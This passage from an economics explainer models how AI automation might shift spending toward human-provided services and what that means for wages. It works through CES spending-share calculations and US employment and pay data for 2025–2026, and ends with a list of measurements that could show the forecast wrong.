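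The recent trend is also in dispute. Mark Zandi of Moody's estimates that spending by the top fifth grew 4 percent after inflation in the year to early 2026, while everyone else's was flat (Fortune, 2026). The Minneapolis Fed compared several measures and found a more complicated picture than headlines suggest. *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* (Liebergen, 2026) reports that by August new data pointed to a smaller gap, though economists warned that borrowing might be hiding the strain on poorer households.

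If Zandi is roughly right, rich Americans are nowhere near a hard limit on what they want. But they spend little of any gain in their wealth. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) cites Federal Reserve estimates that households in the top fifth spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while other households spend 7.5 cents. The wealthiest tenth own about 87 percent of corporate shares and mutual funds. On these figures, a dollar of stock market gains from AI would add about 1.6 cents to consumer spending.

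That figure understates what owners would spend out of a steady flow of profits, because people treat a rise in share prices differently from income. In 2025 the richest fifth of households spent about 56 percent of their pre-tax income. People who live mainly on capital probably spend a smaller share.

### Jobs that owners pay for

If owners of capital end up with most of the income, the pay their spending supports in human services is a product of four numbers:

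pay = owners' share of income × fraction they spend × part that goes to human services × labor content

The table assumes that owners receive 80 percent of national income and that 75 cents of each dollar spent on human services reaches workers, which is close to today's figure for health care. The starting value of 25 percent for human services is close to what the richest fifth spent in 2024, when dining out, health care, education and entertainment made up about 24 percent of their spending, excluding insurance and pensions. The last column shows how much larger the economy would have to be for pay from human services alone to match today's total pay, with labor's share at 52.7 percent.

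| Case | Fraction of income spent | Part to human services | Pay, as share of national income | Growth needed to match today's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners save most of their income | 20% | 25% | 3% | 18-fold |
| Owners spend more | 40% | 25% | 6% | 9-fold |
| Owners also prefer human service | 40% | 50% | 12% | 4-fold |
| Everyone owns a share | 80% | 25% | 12% | 4-fold |

Spreading ownership raises pay here as much as doubling owners' preference for human service, because ordinary households spend a larger share of their income. If the rich saved most of their income, they would employ few people even if they strongly preferred human work.

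Service workers also buy services from one another. If they spend 90 percent of their pay and a fifth of that goes to human services, each dollar they earn supports another 13.5 cents of pay. Repeated rounds of this spending raise the figure in the second row from 6 to about 6.9 percent. The increase is small because most of what workers spend goes to the owners of machines. Patel raised this problem with Imas when he asked whether a human service economy could sustain itself.

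The table leaves out the money owners save, which also pays wages for as long as people help to build factories and data centers.

### When the money goes to land

Owners who have had enough of cheap machine-made goods don't necessarily spend the difference on people. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with a machine-made good, something in fixed supply such as well-located land, and a third good that stands for everything else. If people value the last two equally,

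total rent on land = total resources − spending on the machine-made good

With total resources of 100, rent is 60 when people spend 40 on the machine-made good and 90 when they spend 10. Rents rise only if total spending on that good falls, which happens past the same threshold as in Trammell's model. A lower price alone is not enough, because people might buy so much more that their spending on it holds steady.

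Saturation can therefore make landowners richer instead of creating jobs, and can leave people without land less able to compete for it. In Song's model, the share of land a household uses is a weighted average of its share of land ownership and its share of other purchasing power. Dividing land ownership equally reduces inequality when the people who own the most land also have the most other purchasing power, but can increase it when land had made up for some people's low income. Song leaves wages out of the theory and tests it only on simulated economies, so it shows where money could go but not how much would go there.

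### Redistribution as a condition for new jobs

If owners have enough and other people can't pay, moving income from owners to those people restores demand. We can estimate the effect on jobs from the two household budgets used earlier to calculate labor content. If an owner has the richer household's budget and spends 40 cents of an extra dollar, that spending supports about 22 cents of pay. A poorer household that spends 90 cents supports about 42 cents, even though it buys a less labor-intensive mix of things. Redistribution would nearly double the pay supported by each dollar moved, as long as industries keep their present labor content. If machines did nearly all the work of producing what the poorer household buys, most of the money would return to the machines' owners.

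Imas prefers giving everyone a share of capital through a public fund that pays dividends, like Alaska's Permanent Fund. He thinks such a fund would discourage innovation less than a tax on AI companies. It would also address both problems he studied, because dividends give people money to spend and the fund keeps investing. He would forbid people to sell their stakes, so that anyone without wages would still have capital.

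A fund takes years to pay much, though, and it has to own the right companies. Imas told Patel that a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, could help from the day it became law. But he worries that people living on government checks would depend on whoever is in power, whereas shareholders have property rights. Trammell treated how to raise the money and how to hand it out as separate questions. A government could, for example, use a broad tax to buy shares and then distribute them.

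Redistribution can also make up for workers' losses only if the gains from AI are large enough. Suppose AI does an $80,000 job for $76,000 and the worker finds another job at $50,000. The employer saves $4,000 and the worker loses $30,000, so the saving can't cover the loss. If AI does the job for $10,000, the employer saves $70,000, which is more than twice the worker's loss. Trammell thinks the first situation is possible but unlikely to last, because AI good enough to replace many kinds of workers would probably also make the economy grow quickly.

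Imas is more worried about slow displacement than sudden displacement. A sudden rise in unemployment of 2 or 3 percentage points would be a national emergency and might bring help as fast as the pandemic did. Workers who drift into worse-paid jobs over 20 years, as American telephone operators did between 1920 and 1940, may get no help.

### Countries without AI income

A country that depends on exporting standardized goods could lose its foreign customers to automation. Suppose it earns $40 billion a year from exports, and its residents spend 60 percent of their income on local services and the rest on imports. Each dollar of exports then supports $2.50 of national income, for a total of $100 billion. If machines abroad start making the same goods and export earnings halve, national income falls to $50 billion. The country's teachers and hairdressers also lose half their business, even though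 people want their services as much as before.

Imas described a similar danger to Patel. Exporters of minerals or energy that machines need could gain instead, because they own something scarce. In the example, foreign investments paying $20 billion a year would make up for the lost exports.

Trammell would therefore put buying a broad share of the world's companies ahead of retraining, though he would do both. He thinks poor countries should start buying now because they have so little saved. Patel doubted that countries such as Nigeria own much of the AI supply chain, or that the usual stock indexes would give them enough of it. Imas thinks much depends on whether AI's profits stay with a few companies or spread, as the benefits of electricity did. If freely available models stay only months behind the best ones, businesses everywhere could use them, and buying ordinary shares would be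 enough.

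## Combine the steps in a forecast and check it against jobs data

The steps so far combine into one calculation that goes from growth to spending to pay. The simplest version divides spending into human-provided goods, such as lessons and nursing, and machine-made goods. It assumes that human-provided goods start at 30 percent of spending, close to the three in ten American jobs that Imas counts in the relational sector. They then become ten times as expensive relative to machine-made goods, while real consumption rises fivefold.

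### From growth to spending

The share equation of nonhomothetic CES gives the new ratio of spending on human-provided goods to spending on machine-made ones:

new ratio = old ratio × 10^(1 − σ) × 5^((1 − σ) × gap)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and the gap is the income parameter of human-provided goods minus that of machine-made goods. The human share of spending is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio. The table uses two pairs of estimates from Comin and colleagues, one from 39 countries and one from American households. It also includes a case with an assumed σ of 1.5 and the same income effect as in the cross-country column.

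| Step | Cross-country estimates | US household estimates | Easy substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.57 | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| Gap in income parameters | 0.17 | 0.65 | set to match the cross-country income effect |
| Old ratio (30 ÷ 70) | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| Price effect | 10^0.43 = 2.69 | 10^0.74 = 5.50 | 10^−0.5 = 0.316 |
| Income effect | 5^0.073 = 1.125 | 5^0.481 = 2.17 | 1.125 |
| New ratio | 1.30 | 5.11 | 0.152 |
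| **Human share of spending** | **56%** | **84%** | **13%** |

In the last column, σ is above one, which makes the good with the lower income parameter the luxury, so the gap has to be about −0.15 to give the same income effect.

With the cross-country estimates, a fivefold rise in consumption alone would lift the human share from 30 to about 33 percent. The tenfold price change can change the share much more, and σ determines whether it raises or lowers it. With both changes, the share stays at 30 percent if σ is about 1.05 and falls to about 5 percent if σ is 2. With the stronger income effect from the household data, the share stays at 30 percent if σ is about 1.34.

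Both estimates of σ, though, describe substitution between broad sectors. The forecast depends on how readily people replace a human tutor with a software tutor, which nobody has measured. The nearest estimate, the 1.03 that Duernecker and colleagues found between slow-growing and fast-growing services, would leave the human share at 31 percent, but it compares whole groups of industries.

### Whether people could supply it

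A spending forecast can also imply more human work than there are people to do it. The equation for real consumption used earlier to measure income effects gives total spending, counted in machine-made goods. With the cross-country estimates, the machine-made share falls from 70 to 43.5 percent, so

growth in total spending = 5 × (43.5 ÷ 70)^(−1 ÷ 0.43) = 15.1

growth in human-provided goods = 15.1 × (56.5 ÷ 30) ÷ 10 = 2.8

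Spending rises faster than real consumption in these units because machine-made goods have become cheap. If 30 of every 100 workers provide human services now, and each unit of service keeps taking the same number of hours, a 2.8-fold increase in those services needs 85 workers. That is possible, but it leaves 15 to do everything else.

The household estimates fail this test because they imply 9.9 times as many human-provided goods, which would take about 300 workers for every 100 available. The 84 percent forecast could come true only if machines did at least two thirds of the work on each unit, which would make the goods much less human-provided. Otherwise, workers would run short and real consumption would rise less than fivefold. With σ at 1.5, the quantity of human-provided goods falls by two thirds, and only 10 of the original 30 workers keep their jobs.

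### From spending to pay

Suppose workers receive 75 cents of each dollar spent on human-provided goods, as they do in health care today, and 45 cents of each dollar spent on machine-made goods. Labor's share of spending is then 54 percent, close to the actual American labor share. Now suppose automation cuts the 45 cents to 10. The table shows labor's share of all spending if workers still receive 75 cents of each dollar spent on human-provided goods, and if they receive less.

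| Estimates used | Human share of spending | Labor content 75 cents | Labor content 50 cents | Labor content 25 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-country | 56% | 47% | 33% | 18% |
| US household | 84% | 64% | 43% | 23% |
| Easy substitution | 13% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

With the cross-country estimates, labor's share falls even if the human sector automates nothing. To keep their original 54 percent share, workers would need to receive 88 cents of each dollar spent on human-provided goods.

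Labor content and price are linked, because if machines did part of nursing, nursing would also get cheaper. If human-provided goods became three times as expensive instead of ten times, their share would be 44 percent with the cross-country estimates and 22 percent with easy substitution. The right-hand columns are therefore somewhat too high for the cross-country and household estimates, and too low for easy substitution.

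Total pay buys more than it does now in every cell of the table. Real consumption is five times as large, so a labor share of 10.8 percent would match today's total pay in real terms, and the lowest share in the table is 12 percent. But that money might go to far fewer people. In the easy-substitution case, most people who used to work as teachers or nurses would be looking for other work.

### The pace of structural change so far

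The forecast assumes much larger changes than the postwar economy has seen. In Boppart's figures, goods become 1.6 percent cheaper relative to services each year. At that rate, a tenfold change takes about 145 years. For the whole forecast to happen in 20 years, the relative price would have to change by about 12 percent a year and real consumption grow by more than 8 percent a year.

The most careful projection of the normal pace of change is *The Past and Future of U.S. Structural Change* (Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues, 2026), by economists at two Federal Reserve banks and Princeton. It divides American GDP into five sectors and uses data from 1947 to 2018 to forecast each sector's share in 2038. "Intellectual property products" are mainly software, research and technical services. "Other services" include health, education, leisure and transport.

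They forecast in two ways. One extends the long-run trends in the shares, after filtering out movements shorter than about 20 years. The other projects productivity, preferences and trade, and feeds those projections into a model in which households have nonhomothetic CES preferences for some goods.

| Change in share of GDP, percentage points | Average over 20 years, 1947–2018 | Trend forecast, 2018–2038 | Model forecast, 2018–2038 |
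|---|---|---|---|
| Other services | +4.1 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Intellectual property products | +2.3 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| Durable goods | −2.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Nondurable goods | −4.1 | −2.6 | −1.3 |
| Construction | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

Foerster and colleagues conclude that structural change will continue at a slower pace. The slowdown is clearest in other services, the sector that includes most relational jobs. The 67 percent prediction interval for that sector is −1.1 to +2.5 points in the trend forecast and +0.1 to +2.2 points in the model forecast. The model's interval is too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the model's parameters.

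The share equation gives a more optimistic forecast. If other services start at their 2018 share of 68.2 percent of GDP, and prices and consumption change at Boppart's historical rates, the cross-country estimates imply that their share would rise by 3.4 percentage points in 20 years.

Most of the projected growth in services is also in work that AI does best. Intellectual property products account for 3.5 points of the two service sectors' combined 4.4-point gain in the trend forecast. An earlier version of the study, Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2025), attributes that sector's past growth mainly to software and research becoming more efficient inputs than machinery, and finds that they displaced durable goods almost one for one. Businesses bought the software, so the growth shows little about what households want from people.

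The data end in 2018, before current AI existed, and the method looks only at movements longer than 20 years, so it can't detect a sudden break. The model also holds workers' share of each sector's value added constant. The forecast is therefore a baseline for what would happen without AI. A gain of about one point in 20 years would reabsorb few displaced workers.

### Where Americans found jobs in 2025 and 2026

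Recent employment data can show whether jobs are moving in the predicted direction, but they can't test a forecast that covers decades. The U.S. economy added 885,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

| Industry | Change in jobs, October 2025 to October 2026 | Average hourly pay, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
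| Health care | +377,000 | $36.67 (with social assistance and private education) |
| Social assistance | +142,000 | as above |
| Professional and business services | +269,000 | $46.25 |
| Construction | +124,000 | $42.03 |
| Manufacturing | +78,000 | $37.24 |
| Retail | +63,000 | $26.55 |
| Leisure and hospitality | +16,000 | $23.90 |
| Private education | +6,000 | as for health care |
| Government | −58,000 | |
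| Financial activities | −99,000 | $49.74 |
| Information | −119,000 | $55.70 |

Health care supplied 43 percent of the net gain, and social assistance another 16 percent. Job growth was far more concentrated half a year earlier. In the year to April 2026, health care added 618,000 jobs while all other sectors together lost 367,000, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. The later figures look better partly because they start from October 2025, when professional services were at a low point and many federal workers who had taken buyouts left the payroll.

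Job growth in health care is also slowing. The Department of Labor (2026) put the average monthly gain at 38,000 jobs in the June release and 31,000 in the October release. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that health care added only 17,000 jobs in November. Health care and social assistance together grew by 680,500 jobs in the year to March, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Health care and social assistance employment increased by 2.9 percent* (2026), but by about 519,000, or 2.2 percent, in the year to October.

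The rest of Imas's relational sector barely grew. Leisure and hospitality and private education together added 22,000 jobs, while performing arts and spectator sports lost about 12,000 and child care lost about the same number. In November, leisure and hospitality lost 31,000. If rising incomes were moving workers into jobs that provide human company, restaurants and theaters should be adding jobs too. The growth was in care, and 229,000 of the 519,000 new care jobs were in home health care and in services for individuals and families, which include help for old and disabled people at home. An aging population and public insurance explain that growth at least as well as a growing taste for human attention does.

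Investment in AI created some jobs that a forecast of consumer spending leaves out. Rainey attributes recent growth in manufacturing partly to massive spending on AI. Contractors and builders working on nonresidential projects, which include data centers, added about 135,000 jobs in the year to October, though these jobs last only while construction continues. Residential contractors and builders lost about 40,000 jobs over the same period.

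The losses are harder to attribute. Insurance companies and related firms cut about 90,000 jobs, and computer systems design firms lost about 26,000. But employment barely changed at accounting and bookkeeping firms, which AI should affect as much, and law firms added 23,000 jobs.

A single year of jobs data is limited evidence because the counts are revised. In its January release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the December release cut the September and October figures by a combined 78,000. The loss of 6,000 jobs in November is far below the minimum monthly change of about 122,000 that the Bureau treats as statistically significant.

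### Whether displaced workers moved, and at what pay

Payroll surveys count jobs, so they can't show whether a laid-off insurance clerk now works in a hospital. The indirect evidence is mixed. In December 2025, Indeed Hiring Lab reported that certain health care roles accounted for nearly all of that year's job growth, but that workers outside health care were struggling to find jobs, which pushed up unemployment.

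Unemployment rates by industry of last job give mixed evidence. In October 2026, 6.4 percent of information workers were unemployed, compared with 3.9 percent of the whole labor force before seasonal adjustment. Among finance workers the rate was only 2.3 percent, although their industry had lost 99,000 jobs. Some former finance workers may have found work elsewhere, while others may have retired or stopped looking. The unemployment rate can't distinguish these outcomes because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

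That omission matters now. Rainey reports that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the past year, and that unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November because people left the labor force. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because he thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one and employers are competing for a shrinking pool of workers. If he is right, slow job growth comes from a shortage of workers rather than a lack of demand. But a shortage should push pay up, and hourly pay rose only 3 percent over the year, less than the 3.7 percent rise in prices.

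Workers who move into care would probably earn less. The table below compares average pay in education and health services with pay in the two industries that lost the most jobs.

| Average pay, October 2026 | Per hour | Per week | Weekly pay in education and health, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | $55.70 | $2,061 | 42% lower |
| Financial activities | $49.74 | $1,865 | 36% lower |
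| Private education and health services | $36.67 | $1,203 | |

Part of the weekly pay gap comes from shorter hours, since the average job is 32.8 hours a week in education and health and 37.0 in information. These are industry averages, so they don't measure what the people who moved earned. The education and health average includes doctors and experienced nurses, so a newcomer without a license would usually start below it. But the clerks whom AI displaces first may also have earned less than their industry's average.

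### Measurements that would show the forecast going wrong

The cross-country forecast that human-provided goods will rise to 56 percent of spending depends on human work getting more expensive, buyers paying for it anyway, and the money reaching workers. Researchers can check each of these conditions long before the forecast period ends.

| Measurement | Latest reading | What would count against the forecast |
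|---|---|---|
| Human share of spending within one service, such as tutoring | No regular series | The share falls as the human version becomes relatively more expensive |
| Pay in education and health compared with prices | Pay up 2.0 percent in the year to October, prices up about 3.7 percent | Pay keeps lagging, so human work is not becoming more expensive |
| Jobs in hospitality and private education | +22,000 in a year | They stay flat while incomes grow |
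| Labor content of human-provided goods | About 75 cents of each dollar in health care | It falls below 40 cents |
| Pay of displaced workers in their new jobs | No monthly series | Most take large, lasting pay cuts |
| Size of the labor force | Down 1 million in a year | It keeps shrinking for reasons other than age and migration |

The 40-cent threshold comes from the calculation above. Pay from producing human-provided goods now equals 22.5 percent of all spending (30 percent × 75 cents per dollar). If these goods grew to 56 percent of spending, that pay would still fall below 22.5 percent of all spending once their labor content dropped below 40 cents per dollar.

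The pay data already go against the forecast, but they cover only one year, and the hiring of low-paid home care workers may have pulled down the average. Every two years, the Bureau surveys people who have lost their jobs about both re-employment and earnings. This survey is the best existing source on displaced workers, though its results arrive late.

The elasticity within a single service would be the most useful number, and a tutoring company that sells both kinds of lesson could estimate it. Suppose human lessons become 20 percent more expensive relative to software lessons, and their share of spending on tutoring falls from 60 to 55 percent. The ratio of human to software spending falls from 1.50 to 1.22, and if income effects are negligible over so short a period,

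1 − σ = log(1.22 ÷ 1.50) ÷ log(1.20) = −1.1

so σ is about 2.1, well above the break-even value of 1.05. The estimate is too high if the software also improved in the meantime. If it became 25 percent better at the same price, the human lessons became 50 percent more expensive relative to what the software delivers, and σ is only about 1.5. A company could separate the two effects by changing prices at random for some customers while the software stays the same.
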